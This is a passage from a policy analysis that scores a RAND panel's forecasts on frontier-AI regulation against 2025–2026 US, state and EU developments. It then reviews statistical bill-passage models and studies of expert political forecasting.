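| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government-set safety standards, with possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

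The measures that RAND's panel found least promising thus all have sponsors in Congress. Sponsorship is a first step, but it is weak evidence that a measure will pass. Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, and Celeste Maloy is its one Republican backer. Sara Jacobs's office outlined it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Obernolte, the lead Republican on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, is not formally on the revised version, although Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking. The revision also dropped the bill's preemption clause. It is unclear whether one change caused the other, but if Republican votes depend on preemption, dropping it makes the bill more attractive to safety advocates and less likely to pass.

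Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. This should considerably raise the chance of a serious attempt to pass AI safety legislation, because the majority decides which bills get hearings and votes. It has less effect on the chance that a bill becomes law, because Trump can still veto it and overriding him would take Republican votes.

### Licensing without a statute

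The federal government acted on frontier AI in 2026 through the president and his agencies. In June Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The department lifted the controls after the company added safeguards, as Zimmermann's article notes, and the models returned on 1 July.

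An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication *Lawfare* called the result a de facto licensing system. Hashim and colleagues similarly say that the MONITOR Act, which requires approval before release, in effect formalises what the administration already does.

Export controls rest on powers that Congress granted long before anyone worried about frontier models, so no legislator had to vote for these measures. A panel asked about the odds in Congress could have judged every senator correctly and still missed them, because it would have had to foresee a change of mind in the White House. Bullock dates that change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, whose cyber capabilities he calls unprecedented. Until then, he writes, officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI, and their main response to the subject had been to try to preempt state safety laws.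 The announcement seems to have prompted a shift that many people expected only an accident to bring about.

The executive can quickly reverse actions it took quickly, and its rules are less visible than those in a statute. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The three bills in Congress would also put their regulator in the Commerce Department.

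The administration has also obtained promises from AI companies. On 3 December its AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news outlet Semafor, describes as nonbinding. One goal is for the companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. If they meet the deadline, outside auditors will be at work a year before the Illinois mandate starts. RAND's panel rated audits low as a mandate and preferred them to be voluntary, as they are under the accord.

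### The European timetable

In the European Union, the main events since the panels met had already been scheduled. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

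A forecaster in 2024 would deserve little credit for predicting any of this, since it was in the text of the law. It was harder to predict whether the EU would keep to its own dates. In 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that included postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Ojanen and colleagues describe the package as deregulatory and a response to growing geopolitical competition. The powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

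The European experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues agreed that whether regulation lasts would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the scope or technical details of the law. These events support that view, since the Omnibus kept the principle of regulating high-risk uses but changed the timetable. The panel rated its prediction that a powerful, well-resourced AI Office would exist within five years slightly above the midpoint. That prediction is half fulfilled, because the Office has the powers, but whether it has the resources will only become clear from the cases it brings.

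The panelists' doubt about severe restrictions on larger models has held up in Europe. No EU rule stops a company from training or selling a model because of its size or capability, as long as the company meets its duties. Their doubt has held up less well in the United States, where the government made two of the most capable models in the world unavailable for 19 days. Panelists who answered "unlikely" were presumably thinking of Europe and of longer-lasting restrictions.

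European and American rules have meanwhile become more alike. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a consensus is emerging on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, despite the US government's opposition to state regulation. This requirement has spread furthest of all the measures. It costs companies relatively little because the large ones had already begun to write such frameworks.

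### Scoring the RAND panel

No comprehensive federal statute exists, so the panel's ranking can be compared only with state laws and with actions that needed no statute.

| Measure | RAND panel's view | In state law by December 2026 | Without a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Most promising | Whistleblower protection in California | None of note |
| Voluntary safety standards | Most promising | Cannot be a statute | Nonbinding White House accord |
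| Mandatory audits | Least promising | Illinois, from 2028 | Companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| Mandatory safety standards | Least promising | Developers must follow frameworks they write themselves | None of note |
| Government restrictions on actors | Least promising | None, apart from a filing requirement in Illinois | Export controls on two Anthropic models |

The filing requirement is a borderline case. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. This has the form of a licence, but the company only has to file its details and pay.

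Voluntary standards cannot become law, so this comparison leaves them out and sets disclosure incentives against each of the three measures the panel ranked lowest: audits, mandatory safety standards and restrictions. If only federal statutes count, all four failed, so the ranking cannot be scored. If state statutes count, and a "mandatory safety standard" has to be one that the state itself sets, then disclosure incentives and audits became law, while standards and restrictions did not. Disclosure incentives then differ in outcome only from standards and restrictions, and the panel correctly ranked them above both.

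But the legal safe harbours RAND had in mind are for outside researchers. Whistleblower protection covers employees, so a strict judge wouldn't count it. Disclosure is then a failure too, and the only pairs with different outcomes are those involving audits, which became law while the panel's favourite did not. The score drops from two out of two to none out of one. If one accepts any binding government act, including weakened versions and executive orders, all four measures succeeded and the ranking again can't be scored.

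These results cover only four measures in one country, so they show little about the panel's skill. The comparison also assumes that "promising" was a forecast, which is only partly true. Still, the panel's low opinion of audits fits the later record least well, because a large state passed an audit law almost unanimously and serious federal bills have included some form of audit requirement.

The panel has been most accurate in expecting state action and voluntary action. Both happened, and three states now have binding laws on frontier AI. This was a fairly safe forecast, because California's legislature had already passed SB 1047 by the time the panel met, and a president hostile to federal AI regulation had just taken office. RAND's advice to look beyond the federal government was sound, but a funder who also followed the ranking and gave up on audits would have missed the opportunity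 to support them in Illinois.

The remaining prediction, the panel's clearest, was that comprehensive measures were unlikely to be "adopted by the federal government" within five to ten years. On the ordinary reading, which requires an act of Congress, the prediction has held so far. But the wording leaves open who in the government must adopt the measures. If an informal system in which officials can keep a model off the market counts as a comprehensive measure, the prediction failed within 18 months. Most people would say the system doesn't count, since it has no published standards and covers few companies.

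The absence of a law so far, though, is consistent with almost any forecast. Suppose a pessimist gives a comprehensive statute a 10% chance over ten years, an optimist gives it 50%, and each assumes the same chance each year while no law has passed. The probability of no law after two years is then 0.9^0.2, or about 98%, for the pessimist and 0.5^0.2, or about 87%, for the optimist. Two years without a law therefore favour the pessimist by a ratio of only about 1.12 to 1, which would raise the pessimist's credibility from 50% to 53% for someone who had thought the two equally credible.

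## Statistical models of which bills pass

Legislatures have decided too few AI safety measures since 2025 to test how well experts predict the outcomes. But they have decided hundreds of thousands of bills on other subjects, and several research teams have trained statistical models on those records to estimate whether a given bill will advance. The models don't use anyone's opinion of political feasibility, so their accuracy shows how well a forecaster can do without expert judgment and how much room experts have to do better.

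### Base rates

Members of Congress introduced 68,863 bills between 2001 and 2015, and 2,513 of them, about 3.6%, became law. The rate was 4.3% for House bills and 2.5% for Senate bills, according to Nay's *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016).

AI bills in Congress seem to have done worse. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists 107 of them for 2024 alone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) identifies only one federal law from 2023 to 2025 that bears on private companies developing or using AI. That law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, makes online platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes. One law from at least 107 bills is a rate below 1%, but the two sources define AI bills differently, and a rate based on a single success could easily be several times too high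 or too low.

State legislatures pass AI bills more readily. They enacted about one in eight in 2025, down from 16% (99 of 634) in 2024, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Few of the 144 laws that MultiState counts for 2025 resemble a frontier safety rule. Deepfakes were the subject of 67, while 27 required nothing of anyone and 22 covered only the government's own use of AI. Only 28 put specific requirements on private developers or on companies that use AI. Bills of this last kind may pass at a lower rate. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*, 20 of the 210 bills that could affect private-sector AI in 2025 passed their legislatures, or about 9.5%.

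No full count for 2026 is available yet. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 state AI laws enacted by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. He counted 159 for all of 2025, slightly more than MultiState did. Lawmakers introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in the 2026 sessions, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine. If the second half of 2026 adds as many laws as the second half of 2025 did, the total will be 147, or about 10% of the bills. This percentage is rough because it combines two organisations' counts.

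Base rates also vary widely between legislatures. *More than 1000 AI bills later*, from the think tank AEI, reports that Texas enacted more than a quarter of the 41 AI bills it considered in 2025 on the five most common topics, while New York passed relatively few of its 76. Estimates of the average for all state bills differ too. MultiState puts it below 15%, while *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) puts it above 30%. The higher figure may include resolutions, which often just congratulate someone and pass far more easily than bills.

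Counting bills also understates the chances of ideas, which are what feasibility panels rate. If a sponsor introduces the same proposal in five successive sessions and it passes in the fifth, the base rate is 20% for the bills and 100% for the idea. Bills can also pass after the year in which a tracker counts them. Of the 44 states in the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let bills carry over from 2025, so a few bills counted as failures that year may have passed since.

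### How a passage model works

Nay's model starts from the base rate and adjusts it using each bill's text and facts about its sponsor, committee and timing. To imitate real forecasting, he trained the model only on Congresses before the one he was predicting. He first predicted the 2001 to 2003 Congress, after training the model on bills from 1993 onwards. He then added that Congress to the training data, predicted the next one, and carried on until 2015.

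The text part relies on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A small neural network practises guessing a word from the words around it, and as its guesses improve, words that appear in similar settings end up with similar numbers. Nay trained one such language model on bills that had become law and another on bills that had failed. To score a new bill, he calculated how probable each of its sentences was under both models and combined the results with Bayes' rule:

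P(law, given the sentence) = (p × E) / (p × E + (1 − p) × F)

Each sentence's score is pE / (pE + (1 − p)F), where p is the share of past bills from the same chamber that became law, E is the sentence's probability under the model trained on laws, and F is its probability under the model trained on failed bills. If p is 4% and the sentence is three times as probable under the model trained on laws, its score is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.96), or 11%. The bill's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

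The other information, which Nay calls context, includes the share of the chamber's seats held by the sponsor's party, the number of terms the sponsor has served, and any position the sponsor holds on the committee that receives the bill. It also includes the bill's number of cosponsors, subject, length and month of introduction.

Nay fed the context and the text scores into three standard prediction methods. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts bills by a series of questions, such as whether the sponsor has served more than six terms. A gradient boosted machine also uses trees but builds them in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Nay then used another logistic regression, fitted to past bills, to set the weight of each method's prediction.

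### What text and context contributed

The table shows how each version of the model performed across all 68,863 bills. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen bill that became law a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing at random scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information used | AUC at introduction | Brier score at introduction | AUC with latest version | Brier score with latest version |
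|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber's base rate only | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.58 | 0.035 |
| Text only | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.93 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.83 | 0.031 | 0.87 | 0.028 |
| Text and context | 0.85 | 0.029 | 0.96 | 0.021 |

For predictions made when bills were introduced, context raised the AUC from 0.58 to 0.83, and adding the text raised it only to 0.85. A model using only the text ranked bills fairly well, but its Brier score was no better than the base rate's, so its probabilities were poor. The full model's Brier score was 17% below the base rate's, a real but modest gain across 14 years of bills.

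The scores for the latest version are much higher, but nobody could have made those forecasts when the bills were introduced. For 87% of the bills, the latest version was the original, because nothing further had happened to them. A revised text is therefore already a sign that a committee or chamber has taken the bill up. Nay similarly notes that a text from the second year of a Congress can show that someone is updating the bill, which raises its chances. The AUC of 0.96 partly reflects how easy it is to recognise a bill that is already moving.

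Nay also estimated how much each feature affected the predictions when the others were held constant. Having a sponsor from the majority party considerably raised a bill's predicted chances, especially at introduction, and so did having a longer-serving sponsor. Taxation and foreign trade were the subjects with the largest negative effects. House bills became law more often, but starting in the House slightly lowered a bill's predicted chances once the other features were held constant. Nay warns that these associations may not be causal, so recruiting a majority-party sponsor won't necessarily improve a bill's chances.

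### Committees, state legislatures and Kenya

Most bills die in committee. Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, found that only 13.2% of 51,762 House bills from 1993 to 2011 survived this stage. Nearly 90% of the bills that committees recommended passed a floor vote. In most of the nine Congresses in that period, bills sponsored by a member of the majority party survived committee at two to four times the rate of other bills.

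The researchers trained their model on eight Congresses and tested it on a ninth, in which 828 of 6,571 bills survived committee. Predicting that every bill would die gave an error rate of 12.6%. Information about sponsors and committees lowered the rate only to 11.8%, and adding the words of the bills lowered it to 9.6%. The full model identified 314 of the 828 survivors, fewer than half, and wrongly predicted that 120 other bills would survive.

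The words in bills improved predictions more in this study than in Nay's at introduction, but they don't seem to have measured the bills' merits. The words that predicted survival included "interior", "designate" and "located", which Yano and colleagues link to minor legislation such as local land transfers and the naming of federal buildings. The words that predicted a bill would die included "require" and "prohibit". The researchers suggest that some of the bills that die are statements of position that the sponsor never expects to pass. A bill that requires AI companies to hire auditors looks much more like the "require" and "prohibit" bills, so a base rate that includes the naming of post offices probably overstates its chances.

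Some parts of a bill's content do affect its chances. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz placed 1,007 congressional bills on a political scale, using votes, cosponsors and interest groups' positions, and found that moderate proposals advanced further than partisan ones. This gives some support to an expert who expects a mild audit rule to do better than a strict one, if the mild rule is also more politically moderate.

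Eidelman and colleagues at the policy data company FiscalNote used more than a million bills to build separate models for each chamber of every state legislature. They predicted whether a bill would reach the floor, which happened to 41% of bills in the average state. The rate was below 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts, and 75% in Colorado and Arkansas. Always guessing the more common outcome in each state was right 68% of the time. Models using only titles and short descriptions were right 73% of the time, compared with 76% for sponsor information alone and 81% for information about the committee and the bill. Combining sponsor and committee information raised accuracy to 85%, and adding text raised it to 86%. Including events after introduction, such as amendments and committee votes, raised it to 94%.

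These results may be slightly better than real forecasts would be. The researchers divided the bills into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine, so a model could draw on other bills from the same session and on later ones. Whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party was the most important sponsor feature in Wisconsin but among the least important in Texas.

The accuracy figure in the smallest study is misleading, as Finley's was for tornadoes. Babafemi and Akinfaderin (2020), in *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya*, trained a model on 460 bills from 2009 to 2019, of which 65 became law, and report an accuracy of 81%. But 86% of the bills failed, so a forecaster who always said no would have been right more often. The model's Brier score was 0.15, worse than the score of about 0.12 from quoting the base rate for every bill. A likely reason is that the researchers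 added artificial examples of successful bills to the training data, a common remedy for rare outcomes that tends to push the probabilities up. The model could still rank bills to some extent, with an AUC of 0.73. The month, category and year mattered most for its predictions, and the full text mattered least.

All four models predate today's large language models, which could in principle read a bill along with the news coverage around it. Testing a language model fairly is hard because training data that runs to 2026 may already contain the fate of every bill from 2015. Nay's method avoided this problem by training only on earlier Congresses. A fair test would need bills whose outcome was still open when the training data ended. *From Debate to Statute* (Bosley, Esterling and Park, 2026) applies generative AI to a related problem, tracing how debate in congressional committees influences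 the text of bills, but it doesn't estimate the probability that a bill will pass.

### What the models leave out

A bill can fail while its contents become law as provisions of another bill. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, the political scientists Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson call such bills "hitchhikers". Counting them as successes, they found that lawmaking was more productive, less hierarchical and less partisan than the usual counts suggest. In a post on the research, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, they said they had still to consider proposals enacted through other bills in a later Congress and bills that were only partly enacted.

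Passage models count a bill as a failure even if its contents become law inside another bill, so they will tend to underestimate the measure's chances even when they are right about the bill. The error is probably largest in areas such as tax, where committees regularly combine many small bills into one large one. Supporters of AI preemption have already tried this route. After the Senate removed the moratorium from the 2025 budget bill, they tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and Engine reports that this attempt failed as well. An audit requirement could also be added to a larger bill. Sponsors don't always object to losing their bill number. *Legislation and Perception Changes in Congressional Bills*, an account of a year spent working in Congress, describes offices choosing between a success that voters can trace to them and getting the policy passed.

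Conversely, a bill can pass without its original contents. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, began as a short measure on housing tax rules for members of the armed forces and was 906 pages long shortly before it passed. Nay's model gave it a 23% chance based on the original text and 60% based on the latest one. The 23% was a forecast about a housing tax bill, so it didn't measure the prospects of health reform. State AI bills change in the same way. According to MultiState, Texas's broad AI bill of 2025 lost many of its requirements for private companies before it passed. Its passage would still count as a success in a model.

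Nay's list of features also leaves out important factors such as the president's party, recent disasters and lobbying, although the bill text may partly stand in for lobbying. *Which bills are lobbied?* (Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma, 2020) used wording alone to predict which bills had attracted lobbyists, with an AUC of about 0.86, rising to about 0.95 for heavily lobbied bills. The model does not identify which side the lobbyists were on.

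The most serious obstacle to replacing feasibility panels with a model is that a measure nobody has introduced has no sponsor, committee, cosponsors or date. RAND's panel rated categories such as "mandatory audits" before most of the relevant bills existed, so it lacked the facts that account for most of the models' accuracy when a bill is introduced. A researcher could write a hypothetical bill and try out different sponsors, but the result would still leave out the chance that anybody introduces it. A language model trained on older bills also has hardly any basis for scoring a term such as "frontier model", and retraining it on recent federal bills would give it many examples of failed bills and almost none of successful ones. Another family of models avoids this problem but relies on experts' estimates of what each player wants and how much influence it has.

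### A worked estimate for an AI audit bill

If a House member introduces a bill in January 2027 requiring outside audits of frontier models, a forecast would start from the House base rate of 4.3%.

The sponsor's party also affects the estimate. In Yano and colleagues' figures for nine Congresses, an average of 18.2% of bills from majority-party sponsors survived committee, compared with 6.1% of bills from minority-party sponsors. The rate for all bills was 13.2%. If party matters only in committee, and every bill that becomes law first survives one, a majority sponsor raises the estimate from 4.3% to 5.9% (4.3% × 18.2 / 13.2) and a minority sponsor lowers it to 2.0% (4.3% × 6.1 / 13.2). Democrats will hold the House, so the higher figure applies to a Democratic sponsor.

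If the committee recommends the bill, the estimate rises to 4.3 / 13.2, or about 33%, regardless of who sponsored it. If the House then passes it, as it does with about 90% of such bills, the estimate rises to 33% / 0.9, or about 36%.

| What the forecaster knows | Majority sponsor | Minority sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| It is a House bill | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| The sponsor's party | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| The committee has recommended it | 33% | 33% |
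| The House has passed it | 36% | 36% |

These figures combine studies of different periods, 1993 to 2011 for committees and 2001 to 2015 for enactment. Some bills also bypass committee, which makes the 33% a little too high. The figures are still useful for comparing the steps. Learning the sponsor's party changes the estimated chance of enactment by a couple of percentage points, while a committee's approval multiplies it more than fivefold. Passing the House adds little, because the main remaining obstacles are the Senate and the president.

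The 5.9% estimate is probably too high for this bill. The base rate includes bills on buildings, land transfers and routine renewals, whereas this bill would impose costs on some of the world's richest companies. If about 1% of AI bills pass, the same adjustment for a majority sponsor gives only 1.4%. The calculation also ignores the risk of a presidential veto.

But 5.9% is too low an estimate of the chance that audits will become law by any route, which is what panels care about. Several bills may propose audits, and a provision may pass as part of another bill. If provisions became law inside other bills half as often as in their own (a made-up ratio), 5.9% would become about 9%. A forecaster would then have to decide whether a weaker audit rule in a long defence bill counts.

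For a state bill, the estimate would start at about 10%, but the published studies don't provide the figures needed to adjust it in the same way. Eidelman and colleagues rank the features in each state but don't give separate passage rates for majority and minority sponsors. Audit proposals have done reasonably well in the states lately. Illinois has its audit mandate, and California's governor had signed bills relating to independent audits by mid-September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

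To predict better than the figures for Congress, an expert needs information they leave out, and the committee chair's position on the bill is a good candidate. Yano and colleagues estimated how committee members would vote on each bill from their past votes on bills with similar wording. Using the chair's estimated vote alone lowered the error rate from 11.8% to 10.8%, about as much as using the whole committee's estimated votes. Someone who has talked to the chair could presumably do better than an estimate from old votes.

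## Scored predictions by political and policy experts

Researchers can test whether inside knowledge improves forecasts by comparing the accuracy of experts' predictions with that of a simple rule. They have done this mostly for world politics, wars, strikes and court cases, and only occasionally for legislation.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the longest of these tests and reported it in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio interview with him, describes 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism who made more than 82,000 predictions over 20 years. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* puts the total at about 28,000. Both figures are probably right. According to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the questions offered three possible outcomes. Experts gave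 each outcome a probability, so 28,000 questions would produce about 84,000 probabilities.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Tetlock found that experts' style of thinking mattered far more than their ideology. His "hedgehogs" explain most events with one big idea, while his "foxes" draw on many ideas and hold them more loosely. The table gives scores from Tetlock's book, as listed in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. Higher scores are better.

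| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Contemporary base rates | 0.000 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation from each case | 0.035 |
| Statistical models of trends | 0.070 |

Even the foxes predicted less accurately than a rule that cautiously extended the recent trend in each case. Collins notes that people without expertise did worse still, so expertise helped somewhat.

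Extrapolation works well when there is a series to extend, such as a country's budget deficit. Extrapolating AI law in January 2025 would have meant predicting that no legislature would require audits, which was right about Congress and wrong about Illinois. The finding about hedgehogs applies more easily to AI law. A policy Delphi recruits people for their strong opposing views, so it probably contains more hedgehogs than a panel of generalists.

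In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said his main finding was overconfidence. He was more hopeful about a later project, a series of forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011. His team scored thousands of volunteers, let them revise their probabilities as news came in, and found that it could identify talented forecasters and improve them with training. The best became known as superforecasters. But most of the tournament questions closed within about a year, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts over the five to ten years that RAND's panel considered.

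### Decisions in conflicts

*The Ombudsman* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by undergraduate novices about eight real conflicts. These included a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria, and a then-ongoing dispute between football players and management. Forecasters predicted which decision the parties would reach. According to *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a press release from INFORMS, which published the study, the experts were right 32% of the time and the novices 29%. Guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time.

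With 106 forecasts, the margin of error on the experts' 32% is about nine points either way, so they may have had a modest amount of skill or none. Management Issues, a business website, reports that experts with less than five years' experience were right 36% of the time and more experienced experts 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some methods did much better than unaided judgment in Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. Game theorists and unaided experts were right about a third of the time, compared with 45% for people using structured analogies and 62% for simulated interaction. To use structured analogies, a forecaster lists similar past conflicts, rates how closely each resembles the current one, and predicts the outcome of the closest match. In simulated interaction, people play the two sides and negotiate, and their decision is the forecast.

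Structured analogies would be easy to try on an AI audit bill. One expert might think of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for company audits and passed Congress in 2002, within months of the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. Another might think of the general privacy bills that Congress has failed to pass for years. An expert who writes down only one of these will be overconfident. If she writes down both, with reasons for preferring one, she will at least see that the forecast depends on whether something like Enron happens in AI.

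A fair criticism of the study is that disguising the conflicts, which stopped people from remembering how they ended, also removed everything a specialist knows about the people involved. The experts had to rely on general knowledge of how conflicts go, the kind that helped least. Someone who has dealt with a particular Senate committee for ten years would expect to predict its decisions better than these experts predicted the conflicts.

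### The Supreme Court project

Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, recruited 83 legal experts, of whom 38 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice and 33 held named professorships. Each expert predicted the Court's decisions in cases in their own field, before oral argument, during the term that began in October 2002. They could read anything they liked.

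The researchers compared the experts' predictions with those of a set of classification trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions. They built the trees from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. The trees used six facts about each case: which lower court it came from, its subject, the type of party on each side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the party appealing argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional.

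| | Case outcomes predicted correctly | Individual votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Experts | 59.1% | 67.9% |

The experts were slightly better at predicting each justice's vote but much worse at predicting who would win. Most of the gap in predicting winners came from Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who often held the deciding vote. The experts were most accurate on the justices at the ideological extremes and least accurate on her. When the other eight justices split evenly, an expert who gets only O'Connor's vote wrong has predicted 89% of the votes correctly but gets the outcome wrong.

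Pooling the experts' predictions helped a little. The majority view was right in 40 of the 68 cases and wrong in 21, and the experts tied in seven. If the ties had been resolved correctly at the same rate as the other cases, the majority would have been right about 65% of the time, and the model's lead would have been small enough to be due to chance. Still, the Court reverses roughly two thirds of the decisions it reviews, so someone who always guessed "reverse" would probably have matched the pooled experts.

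The lesson about pivotal votes applies well to AI law because it is about counting votes. Anyone who follows the Senate can predict how 80 or 90 senators would vote on government approval of AI models. The forecast depends on the few who decide whether a bill gets the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate, and they are the hardest to predict. The model's success does not transfer well, because a legislature can ignore a bill, while a court has to decide nearly every case it accepts. There is also no comparable voting record, since no legislature has decided 628 frontier AI bills with the same members.

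### Turning positions into a predicted law

If experts know what each player wants but predict the result poorly, researchers can ask them only for the positions and calculate the result separately. Political scientists tried this in *The European Union Decides* (2006), a book that tested rival models on 66 European Commission proposals. Practitioners who knew the negotiations told the researchers what each government and EU institution wanted on each disputed issue and how much the issue mattered to it. The closing chapter, *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006), compares the results.

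The best predictor was the compromise model, which takes the average of everyone's positions, giving more weight to players who have more power and care more about the issue (their salience):

predicted outcome = sum of (position × power × salience) / sum of (power × salience)

Suppose EU lawmakers are negotiating an audit rule for frontier models. On a scale from 0 to 100, 0 means no outside audit, 50 means a yearly audit by a firm the company hires, and 100 means an audit that a model must pass before release. All the numbers below are invented.

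| Player | Position | Power | Salience | Power × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Commission | 60 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Governments that want strict rules | 80 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Governments that want light rules | 0 | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |

The weighted positions add up to 1,600 + 300 + 1,200 + 0 = 3,100, and the weights add up to 72, so the predicted outcome is 3,100 / 72, or about 43. That is a little weaker than a yearly audit by a hired firm. A plain average of the four positions would be 60. The light-touch governments lower the predicted outcome because they care the most. If they cared half as much, it would rise to 57.

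Averaging also somewhat limits the effect of mistakes on the forecast. If the expert has put Parliament 20 points too high, the prediction moves by only about four points. Procedural models follow the legal order of who proposes and who can block. They depend heavily on the position of one or two pivotal players, so a mistake about one of them can carry over in full to the forecast. These models performed worst in the book. Schneider and colleagues think the main reason is the EU's strong norm of consensus, under which governments accommodate a minority they could legally outvote because they expect to be in the minority themselves some day.

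Another political scientist, Slapin, argued that measurement error could explain why procedural models performed poorly. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) replied in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error* that his result depended on an unrealistic assumption and that the bargaining models' advantage was robust.

An unweighted average often beat models with much more theory behind them. A serious limitation for forecasting AI law is that the researchers included only proposals that had reached a decision. The compromise model never predicts that negotiations will collapse, so it can estimate how strict an audit law would be if one passed, but forecasters need another way to estimate the probability that one passes. It is also unclear whether a model that depends on consensus works in the US Congress, where the majority party has less reason to accommodate the minority.

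The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had been selling forecasts from a more elaborate model of this type for years. It starts from similar expert estimates and then simulates players challenging one another until positions settle. The CIA tested it in real time against the agency's own analysts. The Hoover Institution quotes Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, as saying that the model was "accurate 90 percent of the time" on scores of issues. Feder reported in a 1995 article on the trials that conventional analysis was about as accurate. The model was more precise, hitting the exact outcome about twice as often as the analysts, whose forecasts were vaguer.

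In the EU study, Bueno de Mesquita's model was only slightly more accurate than the procedural models and far less accurate than the compromise model. Schneider and colleagues attributed its good results in an earlier, smaller test to luck. Bueno de Mesquita has since defended the general approach. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), he answered Tetlock by citing hundreds of real-time forecasts in which certain models had beaten expert judgment. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) introduced a revised model that outperformed its competitors in most tests on EU data.

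These findings are consistent with experts being better at identifying what each player wants than at predicting outcomes, but they don't prove it. The EU researchers compared models only with one another, so the practitioners might have predicted outcomes just as well if asked. The CIA's analysts, who did predict outcomes, were about as accurate as the model. In the Supreme Court project, experts predicted votes no better than a method based on six crude facts. The safest reading is that experts know the committed players' positions quite well, and that a simple average of those positions makes better use of this knowledge than the experts' intuition does.

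### How often the status quo holds

Predicting that nothing will change takes little effort and is hard to beat. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) measured how hard it is to beat. They asked Washington lobbyists to name the last federal issue they had worked on, which gave a random sample of 98 issues weighted towards those with the most lobbying. They then followed these issues for four years, from 1999 to 2002.

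| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Someone who predicted "no change" on every issue would have been right 69% of the time after two years and 59% after four. Yackee (2010), reviewing the book, asked whether change on 40% of issues within four years is evidence of a bias towards the status quo or of frequent policy change. For a forecaster, "no change" is the best single guess, but policy changed on 41% of issues within four years, more than ten times the 3.6% of congressional bills that become law.

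Most of that difference arises because the researchers counted issues rather than bills. One of the 98 issues was a proposal to let poor countries in Africa use generic AIDS drugs without paying the patent holders. Congress dropped it from a trade bill, so it would be a failure in a count of bills, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

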